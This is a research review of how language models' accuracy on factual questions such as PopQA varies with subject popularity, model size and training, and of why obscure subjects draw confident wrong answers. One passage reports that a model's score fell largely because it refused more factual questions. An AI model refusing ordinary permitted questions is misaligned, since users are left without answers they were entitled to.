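Models tend to answer questions about country, sport and colour accurately, and their accuracy on these questions has a low correlation with the subject's popularity. On country questions, no model in the 2022 tests showed any trend with popularity. Models are unlikely to have memorised the locations of obscure villages as well as those of famous cities. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the models were often guessing.

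A model can guess well by giving the most common answer or by using the subject's name. Few colours exist, so a model that answers "red" to every colour question will be right fairly often. Similarly, a handful of sports cover most of the subjects in the sport questions. Names also give clues, as a village with a Polish-sounding name is probably in Poland. Guesses based on names sometimes fail. When asked "In what country is Pierre?", GPT-3 answered France, presumably because the name is French. The gold answer is the United States, where Pierre is the capital of South Dakota.

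Neither method works well for questions about directors and authors, because there are many possible answers, each is correct for only a small share of the questions, and a title seldom hints at who made the work. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the model has stored the fact. Models had relatively low accuracy on these relations in 2022, and larger models' accuracy often correlated strongly with the subject's popularity.

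Occupation falls in between. Mallen and colleagues group it with author and director, as a relation with low accuracy and, in large models, a high correlation between popularity and accuracy. But a few occupations are very common, so some answers will be right by luck when models fall back on "politician" for little-known people, as Chauhan notes they sometimes do.

A tester can estimate how much guessing adds. For each relation, find the one reply that would pass the most questions, and call the share it passes g. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest with success rate g. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)g, which rearranges to

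k = (a − g)/(1 − g).

If 40% of the questions about a relation had the same answer, a model with 70% accuracy would recall about half the facts, and one with 40% accuracy might recall none. The true share is probably lower than this estimate, because clues in names let a model guess correctly more often than it would by always giving the most common answer.

### What the 2022 tests found

Mallen and colleagues tested ten models: four from the OPT family with 1.3 to 13 billion weights, four from the GPT-Neo family with 1.3 to 20 billion, and two versions of GPT-3. Larger models did clearly better over all the questions. The largest GPT-Neo model scored 25% and GPT-3 scored 35%.

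Most of that gain came from popular subjects. Accuracy rose with model size for subjects with more than 10,000 monthly views and stayed relatively flat for less popular ones. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo scored 15% with 6 billion weights (16% according to the paper's introduction) and 16% with 20 billion, while davinci-003 scored 19%. Judging from the overall scores, GPT-Neo 20B got about 28% of the other 10,000 or so questions right and davinci-003 got about 41%, a gap of about 13 points, compared with 3 on the least popular ones.

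With 4,000 questions, each score in the tail has a margin of error of a little over 1 point, so 15% and 16% are practically the same result, but the gap between 15% and 19% is too large to be chance. The cause of that gap is less certain, because GPT-3 had more weights and different training text than GPT-Neo, and its prompt included no solved examples.

Guessing also makes the gain from model size on little-known subjects look smaller than it is. Suppose that guesses succeeded on 10% of the facts a model didn't know. By the formula above, scores of 15% and 19% would then correspond to knowing about 6% and 10% of the facts, so a larger model that scored only 4 points higher would know nearly twice as many. The 10% is only an illustration, but some guesses probably do succeed, because some questions ask for a country, sport or colour and short gold answers are matched loosely.

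Mallen and colleagues concluded from these results that larger models reliably know facts about less popular subjects, but they did not expect models of practical size to do so for subjects far into the long tail.

### Does scale help in the tail?

Kandpal and colleagues, also in 2022, found contrary evidence. Within one family of models, BLOOM, accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. However, they used the kind of question set that Mallen and colleagues distrusted.

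Models released since then cover a much wider range of sizes. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 models 1,400 factual questions, such as when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Of these models, 93 are open and have a publicly known size, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Their average score rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in weights, and size accounted for 91% of the variance in scores.

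Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity, using six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to the tier of the first landmark that answered it correctly. The effect of size differs greatly between tiers:

| Tier | First landmark to answer correctly | Gain per tenfold increase in weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 14.4 points |
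| 3 | Qwen3, 32 billion | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen3, 235 billion | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 points |
| 7 | none | 2.2 points |

Li describes each tier's accuracy as an S-shaped curve. Accuracy stays low up to a certain model size, climbs steeply over a range of sizes, and levels off once models can recall nearly all the facts in the tier. For more obscure facts, the climb starts at a larger size. A researcher who tests only models below that range sees a flat line and may conclude that size makes no difference.

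This may well have happened in 2022. If davinci-003 had the 175 billion weights of the original GPT-3, its 4-point lead over GPT-Neo 6B on the rarest PopQA questions is a gain of about 2.7 points per tenfold increase in weights. That is close to the figure for Li's seventh tier, where even the largest open models are still near the bottom of the curve.

The table can't prove this account, though, because the sorting method partly creates the pattern. A question is in tier 3 because a 32-billion-parameter model answered it correctly and a 7-billion-parameter one didn't, so accuracy on tier 3 is bound to rise between those sizes, at least for similar models. Tier 7 holds the questions that every landmark model got wrong, so its accuracy is bound to look flat. Li also dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, which strengthens the link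 between accuracy and size. The steady rise in the overall score across dozens of models that weren't used to sort the questions is better evidence.

Li also found that, among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores for models of a given size rose by only 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval that includes zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, the gain was about 2 points a month. Better training methods have made models of a given size much better at reasoning but have hardly increased the number of obscure facts they can state. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the number used per token.

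Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked whether large models lack rare facts or store them but fail to produce them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. First they gave a model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and either let it continue the text or asked it the question. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's eight attempts were correct. Then they asked four questions without the passage, including two reversed so that the subject became the answer. They counted the fact as known only if the model passed all four.

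For Gemini-3-Pro they report these figures on the fifth of facts from the least viewed pages and the fifth from the most viewed:

| Gemini-3-Pro | Least viewed fifth | Most viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts known without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts known with reasoning | about 83% | about 96% |

Multiplying the rows shows that, without reasoning, the model both stored and knew roughly 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. With reasoning, it reached about 79% and 95%. These scores are stricter than PopQA's, which asks about each triple in only one direction and with one wording. The facts also differ from PopQA's, so the percentages don't apply to PopQA. Still, the model could reliably state most of the facts from the least viewed fifth of pages, which is well beyond what the 2022 forecast allowed for.

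How many facts a model stores depends largely on its size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither stored nor knew fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. The gap in storage between rare and popular facts was also much wider for the 4-billion-weight model than for Gemini-3-Pro. The storage figures may be somewhat high, because the passage may help a model guess the answer. The researchers tried to choose answers that a reader couldn't guess from the context, but a hundred words of context are still a strong hint.

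The two studies seem to disagree on whether reasoning helps with rare facts, probably because they tested different kinds of rare fact. Calderon and colleagues found larger gains on rare facts (20 points for Gemini-3-Pro) than on popular ones (11 points). Li found the greatest benefit in the middle tiers and none in the seventh. Nearly all the rare facts in the first study were stored, so reasoning could help the models recall them. Every landmark model failed on the facts in Li's seventh tier, and many of those facts may not be stored at all.

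The 2022 finding is therefore correct for the models of the time, but the forecast has proved wrong. Larger models do recall more about little-known subjects, but each gain takes a tenfold increase in weights, and even the largest models are still more accurate on popular subjects.

### PopQA scores published since 2022

Newer PopQA scores fit this picture, as far as they go:

| Model | Accuracy | Conditions | Published |
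|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 35% | full set | Mallen and colleagues, 2022 |
| Llama-3-8B | about 38% | about 500 questions | Chauhan, 2026 |
| GPT-5 mini | about 45% | plain prompt | Zong and colleagues, 2026 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | about 56% | plain prompt | Zong and colleagues, 2026 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.5% | about 500 questions | Chauhan, 2026 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | about 500 questions | Chauhan, 2026 |
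| ChatGPT | 29.3% | 1,399 rare subjects | Asai and colleagues, 2023 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 27.3% | 1,399 rare subjects, clearer names | Crespin and colleagues, 2026 |

GPT-4o, a large model from 2024, has the highest score, well ahead of the newer but smaller GPT-5 mini, as expected if the number of stored facts depends mainly on model size. But the teams used different prompts and marking rules, so a gap of a few points between rows from different papers is weak evidence of a difference between the models. An 8-billion-parameter model now scores slightly higher than GPT-3 did on the whole set, which suggests that training has improved since 2022, even if later gains at a fixed size have been small.

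The table omits the largest models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which seem to have no published PopQA scores. Li's questions are the nearest substitute. In 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on them overall, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%. On the sixth tier, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, against 43.9% for GPT-5. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the study, scored 16.5% on that tier without reasoning and 46.4% with it. These models would very likely beat GPT-4o on PopQA, but their scores on Li's questions can't be converted into PopQA scores.

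A model can also score low on such a test by refusing to answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, compared with 73.5% for Opus 4.6. Li attributes the drop largely to more frequent refusals, which count as failures, as they do in PopQA accuracy.

### Popularity when the model chooses what to say

PopQA picks the fact and the model has to supply it. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, instead asked models to list everything they knew about a subject, as triples. They then measured precision, the share of listed facts that a collection of Wikipedia and web texts supported, and recall, the share of facts from those texts that the model had listed. For popularity they used the number of statements about the subject in Wikidata. They tested three models in June 2026, on 200 subjects from each of three groups:

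| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | precision | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| GPT-5.4 | recall | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | precision | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | recall | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| Llama 4 Scout | precision | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| Llama 4 Scout | recall | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.081 |

GPT-5.4 listed a much larger share of the facts about popular subjects than about less popular ones, but the facts it listed were about equally reliable in all three groups. It seems to write less about subjects it has learned less about. As popularity rose, DeepSeek V3.2 listed a larger share of the facts and its statements became more reliable, with most of the improvement between the middle and top groups. Llama 4 Scout listed so few facts about any subject that popularity made hardly any difference.

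The prompt accounts for some of the rise in recall because it included a hint that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones as few as 5 or 10. A model that followed this hint would list more facts about famous subjects regardless of how much it knew. The subjects in the bottom group are also less obscure than their ranking suggests, since every subject had at least 10 Wikidata statements and an article of at least 2,000 characters.

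GPT-5.4's accuracy on PopQA may not be as steady as its precision. A model writing its own list can leave out facts it is unsure of, but on PopQA it fails a question if it leaves out the requested fact.

### Which measure of popularity predicts recall best

Page views are among the most common measures of popularity, as Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, note, but they are only a stand-in for how much people have written about a subject. The main alternatives come closer to the text in different ways:

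| Measure | What it counts | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | visits to the subject's Wikipedia page | PopQA |
| Hyperlinks | Wikipedia links to the subject | EntityQuestions |
| Wikidata statements | stored facts about the subject | *Beyond Questions* |
| Subject–relation count | how often Wikipedia states that kind of fact about the subject | WiTQA |
| Subject–answer count | training texts that mention both the subject and the answer | Kandpal and colleagues |

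Li compared page views with sitelinks, the number of Wikipedia language editions that have an article on the subject. (These are not the hyperlinks that EntityQuestions counts.) Li correlated each measure with the share of models that answered a question correctly. The correlation was 0.50 for sitelinks, on 557 questions, and 0.77 for page views, on the 78 questions for which Li had them. Adding sitelinks to page views barely improved the prediction. With so few questions, the 95% interval for the page-view correlation runs from about 0.67 to 0.85, which is still above the figure for sitelinks. The 0.77 isn't comparable with the 0.4 for GPT-3 on PopQA, because averaging over many models removes much of the randomness in any one model's replies.

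Both of these measures describe the subject as a whole, but a famous subject can have obscure facts. Most texts that mention a famous bridge give its name, for example, but few say when it opened. Li found that accuracy rose more with popularity for names than for founding years. For subjects with 1 to 5 sitelinks, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right year 26% of the time. For subjects with 16 or more, the figures were 73% and 47%.

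Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, built WiTQA, a dataset of 14,837 questions on 32 relations, to measure this. They matched the opening sections of Wikipedia articles against Wikidata and counted how often each subject-relation pair appeared. George H. W. Bush, for example, is more popular than about 90% of the subjects in WiTQA, but the pair linking him to where he studied is only around the 42nd percentile by frequency. They tested ten models, from one with 60 million parameters to GPT-4.

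Accuracy rose consistently with the subject–relation count and with a plain count of the subject's appearances, but not with page views. Even a model with 770 million weights answered up to 80% of questions correctly when the subject–relation count exceeded 1,000, while GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped sharply when the count was below 10. The large models also did well on common kinds of fact about rare subjects, which page views alone would not predict.

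This favours the subject–relation count, with some reservations. Maekawa and colleagues chose their questions to cover a wide range of that count, which makes its effect easier to see than that of page views. They also pooled the relations in these plots, so some of the trend may come from guessing if easily guessed relations such as country have high counts. The count is of little use on PopQA itself, where it is zero for 65% of the questions, while page views still distinguish between the subjects of those questions.

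Kandpal and colleagues counted the training texts that mention both the subject and the answer, and found that accuracy on common question sets rose with this count. In principle, the count should be the best predictor of accuracy because it comes closest to measuring how often the model saw the fact. But it requires both the answer and the training text, and PopQA's makers chose page views to avoid needing either. The counting is feasible for small open models. *LMEnt* (2025) breaks down the PopQA accuracy of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights by both popularity and fact frequency.

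No study has compared all five measures on the same questions and models, but the evidence so far suggests that measures predict recall better when they come closer to counting how often the particular fact appears in the training text. For a PopQA test of a model whose training text is secret, page views within each relation remain the most practical choice.

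## Why little-known subjects draw wrong answers

When a model gives a false answer on PopQA, it fails to recall the fact and then states something else when it could have declined. These two failures have different causes. A model with no memory of a subject could still avoid false statements about it by replying "I don't know".

Failed recall doesn't always mean that the fact is missing from the weights, as Calderon and colleagues found for Gemini-3-Pro.

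### How a common answer displaces the right one

To answer "What is Thomas McMurtry's occupation?", a model has to estimate how probable each occupation is for that person, written P(object | subject, relation), where the bar means "given". A model that has learned only how common each occupation is overall, P(object | relation), gives everyone the same answer. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) argues that unbalanced training text pushes models to learn P(object | relation) instead. In one of its examples, a model asked for the capital of Arno, a department of Napoleonic France, answers Rome instead of Florence.

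A small invented case shows the pressure. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements about occupations, of which 990 describe politicians and 10 describe McMurtry, a test pilot. A model that ignores names does best by giving "politician" a probability of 0.99 and "test pilot" 0.01. Training penalises it by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct continuation:

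- for each statement about a politician, −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01;
- for each statement about McMurtry, −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6.

The average penalty is only 0.056. If the text had 500 statements of each kind, the average penalty for ignoring the names would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69, about twelve times as large. With the unbalanced text, the model therefore gains little by learning who McMurtry is, and until it learns this, it answers "politician" with 99% confidence.

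A model that used the names could do better than the shortcut, though, by bringing the penalty down to zero for everyone. The argument gives a reason a model might learn rare facts late or badly, but it doesn't prove that the model can't learn them.

A model with a faint memory of McMurtry may still give the wrong answer. Suppose its prediction combines the memory of the person, with weight w, and the overall frequencies of answers, with weight 1 − w. "Test pilot" then gets a probability of w + 0.01(1 − w) and "politician" gets 0.99(1 − w), so the right answer wins only if w exceeds about 0.49. For film directors, the most common name might account for just 2% of statements, and a weight of about 0.02 would be enough. Under this simple assumption, displacement matters most for relations with a few dominant answers, such as occupation or country.

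Experiments confirm that imbalance alone can make a common answer displace a rare one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned five models on invented facts, such as where or when an event took place. One kind of case was 10 to 100 times as frequent as the other. They then took the share of rare cases that drew the common answer and divided it by the share of common cases that the model got right:

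| Model | Place, 10:1 | Place, 100:1 | Time, 10:1 | Time, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | 74.4% | 45.7% | 70.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 70.5% | 36.6% | 59.4% |
| GPT-J-6B | 28.8% | 76.0% | 24.0% | 45.9% |
| Phi-2-2.8B | 32.6% | 67.9% | 23.1% | 50.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 30.4% | 60.0% | 16.5% | 26.3% |

The rare cases were in the training data, so the models had seen the answers that they failed to give.

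Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, went further and trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, with ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. The rate R followed

R = α log(P/P₀),

where P is the ratio of common to rare cases, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in the imbalance thus adds the same number of percentage points. The rate also rose when the part of the prompt that distinguished the two cases was short compared with the part they shared.

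Larger models were more prone to replace rare answers with common ones in these tests, which seems to conflict with the finding that larger models recall more obscure facts. The number of facts probably explains the difference. The artificial datasets are small enough for even a small model to store, but real text contains far more facts than a small model can hold. A larger model may generalise more readily from common cases and still score higher on PopQA because it stores many more facts.

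Liu and colleagues showed on PopQA that competing wrong answers lower a model's accuracy. They collected the wrong answers that a model rated most probable, then trained it to make those less likely and the right answer more likely. The base version of Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 16.3% before this training. Training on the right answers alone raised it to 38.5%, and suppressing the wrong ones as well raised it to 48.6%. Training only on the comparison between right and wrong answers lowered accuracy to 13.1%, since a model can satisfy that objective by making both less likely. The wrong answers came from the model's own output, so the experiment doesn't show that they were common in the training text.

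Some PopQA errors don't fit the simple account at all. GPT-3 named Sachin Kundalkar as the director of *The White Suit*, and that can hardly be the most common answer to questions about directors. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, offer a possible explanation. They trained a small model, with 44 million weights outside its embeddings, on made-up biographies that gave six facts about each person, including birthplace, university and employer. Learning went through three stages:

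1. The model quickly learned how common each birthplace, university and so on was overall, which is P(object | relation).
2. Its performance then stayed flat for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people.
3. Finally, it learned facts about individuals.

Models in this setting pass through a stage where they have learned the relation but not the subject. A model may never get past that stage for subjects that appear rarely in real text, though this is an inference from the small model.

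Zucchet and colleagues also asked the model about people who weren't in its training data. As soon as it began to learn about individuals, it gave confident wrong answers about them, rather than spreading its predictions over many answers as it would have if it had relied on overall frequencies. It was less confident than it was about people in its training data, but more confident than it should have been. An unfamiliar name can therefore lead a model to a specific answer that isn't the most common one, perhaps because the name resembles others it has learned. GPT-3's reply about *The White Suit* looks like this kind of error.

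### Facts seen only once in training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion through a statistical argument that does not depend on how any particular model works. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they derive a minimum error rate for base models from the share of facts that appear only once in the training text.

This explanation comes from an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a text contains ten statements about birthdays: four about one person, three about another, and one each about three more people. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next statement will concern somebody new is the share of statements about people mentioned only once, which here is 3/10. If questions arrive in the same proportions as statements, a model trained on this text will be asked about an unknown person about 30% of the time. It can only guess that person's birthday, and 364 of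 the 365 possible answers are wrong, so a model that always answers will make errors on roughly 30% of questions.

Those errors are about people the text never mentioned. The number of people mentioned exactly once gives an estimate of how many were never mentioned. A model could in principle memorise the birthdays of everyone mentioned once.

The theorem makes this precise. With at least 99% probability,

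error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays E is 364, so the second term is only about 0.005. With s = 0.20 and N = 100 million, the error rate is at least about 18% minus δ. With the same s and one million examples, the third term is 0.118 and the minimum falls to about 8% minus δ. With 10,000 examples the bound is below zero, so it is uninformative.

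Its assumptions are strict:

- Someone draws the correct answer to each question at random, independently of the others, so that no pattern helps the model.
- Each fact can be written in only one way.
- The training text contains no errors. Real text does, which should push the error rate up.
- The test questions occur with the same frequencies as in training.

PopQA doesn't meet most of the theorem's assumptions. The spelling of a village's name gives a clue to its country, and a question can have several gold answers. For a colour question with ten possible colours, E is 9 and the second term alone lowers the minimum error rate by 22 percentage points. The argument fits birthplaces and parents better. PopQA also includes each question once, however often the fact appears in text, so obscure facts carry more weight than the theorem assumes. The share of facts that appear only once in a training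 text therefore can't be used to predict a PopQA score.

The term δ connects this argument to declining to answer. It measures how much the training text and the model differ in how often they produce the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. A base model that said "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person would make none of these errors, but it would use that phrase far more often than its training text does, so its δ would be large and the minimum error rate would fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a larger δ could lower its training penalty by rescaling its probabilities. On this account, a base model states falsehoods because it imitates text whose writers mostly knew the answers.

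The result builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which deals with text that a model writes without a prompt. That paper found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training text, so any errors on such facts must have another cause, such as displacement or too little capacity. *Innovation* (2026) examines the limits of the 2023 bound. One version of the bound becomes uninformative once the training text is too large relative to the number of plausible statements it leaves out, and avoiding this requires a further assumption about regular probabilities.

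In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship, first with very simple models that predict each item of a film record from the previous item alone. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records among those the models produced rose from about 0 to about 50%. With perfectly calibrated models, the bound would have been 100% when all the facts were once-seen, but miscalibration rose as well.

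Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 models on 10,000 made-up biographies. Again, the models made fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. The researchers also deliberately changed the models' calibration by repeating some training examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements and early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10%. Experiments therefore support the link between once-seen facts and false statements, but its strength depends on the model. The link also concerns text that the models wrote freely, whereas PopQA is closer to the direct questions, for which Miao and Kearns measured a separate error rate.

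### Whether a model registers that a subject is unfamiliar

A model can decline to answer at the right times only if it has internal signals that distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such signals in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

Researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then examined the model's internal activity at the last token of the subject's name with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into a few directions from a very large set. People can often interpret these directions individually.

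Some directions were active almost only for known subjects, and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the "unknown" directions was active for "Michael Joordan", an invented player called Wilson Brown, and *20 Angry Men*, but not for the real names they resemble. The same directions distinguished known from unknown subjects across all four kinds of subject. The best ones were in the model's middle layers and were active before it had produced any part of an answer.

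To find out whether these signals affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues altered them in the instruction-tuned version of the smaller model, with 2 billion weights. They put 100 questions about unknown subjects for each test:

- Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the model decline almost every time.
- Removing the model's ability to write that signal greatly reduced the number of times it declined.
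- Strengthening the "known" signal reduced declining slightly. In one example, the model then made up an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

Strengthening the "unknown" signal could make the model decline a question about a famous player. The experiment also strengthened random directions for comparison. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-weight model and Llama 3.1 8B.

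The researchers found the directions in the base model, which has not been trained to decline questions. Instruction tuning therefore seems to link declining to a signal that already exists. Experiments support this link in the models tested, and it contradicts the idea that a model gives false answers because it has no information about what it doesn't know.

The "unknown" signal also affects recall. When a model recalls a fact successfully, early parts of the network combine the tokens of the subject's name, and later parts called attention heads copy facts about the subject to the place where the answer will appear. Strengthening the signal made these heads attend less to the name, even when the subject was famous. Unfamiliarity can thus make a model more likely to decline to answer and less likely to retrieve the little it has stored about the subject.

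These experiments leave out the subjects that matter most for PopQA. Ferrando and colleagues dropped cases between known and unknown, but many PopQA subjects belong there because their names appeared in the model's training data, yet the model lacks the fact needed to answer. Such a name might trigger the "known" signal and lead the model to answer anyway. This could plausibly explain many PopQA errors, but the experiments don't test it.

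The same team also looked for signs of uncertainty about particular answers. In an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion weights, one direction was more active just before wrong answers than before right ones. It also responded to ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information. Given one wrong and one right answer chosen at random, this direction would rank them correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model answered all of these questions, even though its internal activity carried some information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

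### Confident errors after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning can teach a model to decline questions, but it also changes the model's confidence when it answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 12,509 questions from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA. They used greedy decoding and accepted an answer if it matched a known name as a whole word.

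Their measure of confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99, it is the cube root of their product, about 0.96. The researchers counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers above that threshold:

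| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 times | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 times | 3.2% | 10.5% |
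| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 times | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Confident wrong answers increased 10 to 35 times partly because tuned models were more confident in general, and they also gave many more confident right answers. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose less, by about 3 to 10 times. That still makes a model's probabilities much less useful for deciding which answers to trust. For the tuned versions of Mistral-7B and both Qwen3 models, about one in four near-certain answers was wrong.

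Grading mistakes don't explain the result. Two people checked 500 of the confident errors without knowing which model had produced them, and confirmed that 493 were false.

The exact sizes are less certain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, the main comparison lists 50 confident errors before tuning and 1,768 after, while the test of prompt formats lists 92 and 924. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after tuning in the main comparison, but rises on both PopQA and TriviaQA in a breakdown by dataset. In all the tables, confident errors rose at least several times over.

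Tuned models normally receive questions in a chat format, which might itself raise confidence. Huang and colleagues therefore also gave them a bare question followed by "A:". These are the confident errors among all 22,267 questions:

| Model | Base, with examples | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

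Without the chat format, the tuned models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the effect, but removing the chat format eliminated about half of the extra errors for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. The control also isn't exact, since the base models' prompt contained an instruction and two solved examples that the bare prompt lacked. Tuning by itself does raise confidence in wrong answers, but the format seems to matter at least as much for two of the three models.

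On PopQA, confident errors were most frequent for subjects with 10 to 10,000 monthly page views. Judging by Chauhan's sample, that range covers most of the dataset. The result therefore shows that these errors occur mainly outside the famous subjects, but it doesn't identify a narrow range of popularity where they peak. It is consistent with the idea that half-familiar names cause confident errors, but also with many other explanations.

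To see when the confidence appears, Huang and colleagues followed the Tulu 3 version of Llama-3.1-8B through its stages of training. The answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so length can't explain the changes:

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| After imitating example replies | 258 | 8% |
| After learning to prefer some replies to others | 621 | 12% |
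| After rewards from automatic checks | 852 | 13% |

The paper mainly blames the preference stage, which uses a method called direct preference optimization. This method rewards the model for widening the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected replies, no matter how wide the gap already is. Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by putting a ceiling on the gap in Mistral-7B. After eight passes through the training data, the ceiling cut confident errors from 2,409 to 1,559. After a single pass, it cut them only from 1,630 to 1,591. The missing ceiling clearly does harm when training runs long, but it explains little of the original rise. The Tulu 3 errors had also already quadrupled before preference training began.

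A model's unwillingness to decline a question is also separate from its confidence in the answer. The chat prompts told the models to answer with only the name of an entity, which discourages "I don't know". In a separate test, the researchers told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. This removed 5.6% of its confident errors but kept only 65.2% of its correct answers. The model became more cautious, but rarely on the questions it had confidently answered wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring rules that give no credit for declining may add to the problem by rewarding guesses during development.

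The work on familiarity signals and the findings of Huang and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Huang and colleagues translated the activity at each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there, and found no early difference between confident right answers and confident wrong ones. Both became definite only in roughly the last 15% of layers. But this method shows only the emerging answer. It can miss a signal in the middle layers that a name is unfamiliar, because such a signal need not favour any particular word.

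### When popularity makes little difference

If unfamiliarity controlled the whole process, a model's errors about obscure subjects should look different from its errors about famous ones, perhaps with more admissions of uncertainty. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, found no such difference. They rephrased questions about facts from CounterFact, a dataset of triples, and kept the facts that Llama-2-7B-chat got right with one wording and wrong with another. They then sorted about 200 of the errors by hand:

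| Page views in a year | Wrong entity | Uncertain reply | Irrelevant reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 10,000 | 28 | 12 | 11 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 26 | 8 | 16 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 27 | 9 | 16 |
| over 1 million | 28 | 9 | 14 |

The type of error did not correlate significantly with popularity, but each group had only about 50 errors, so a difference of 15 percentage points between two groups could easily have gone unnoticed. The least popular group also extends to about 830 views a month, so it includes subjects that PopQA users would not call especially rare.

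The selection of facts matters more, because Jiang and colleagues studied only errors on facts that the model could state when the wording suited it. The study therefore leaves out facts that the model had never stored. It shows that a model can fail on a famous subject in much the same way as on an obscure one, because retrieval depends on the wording as well as on the fact. Jiang and colleagues did find a weak link between popularity and how often the model failed, with more errors for less viewed subjects. Their results limit how much popularity can explain about the form of an error, but popularity may still affect the number of errors.

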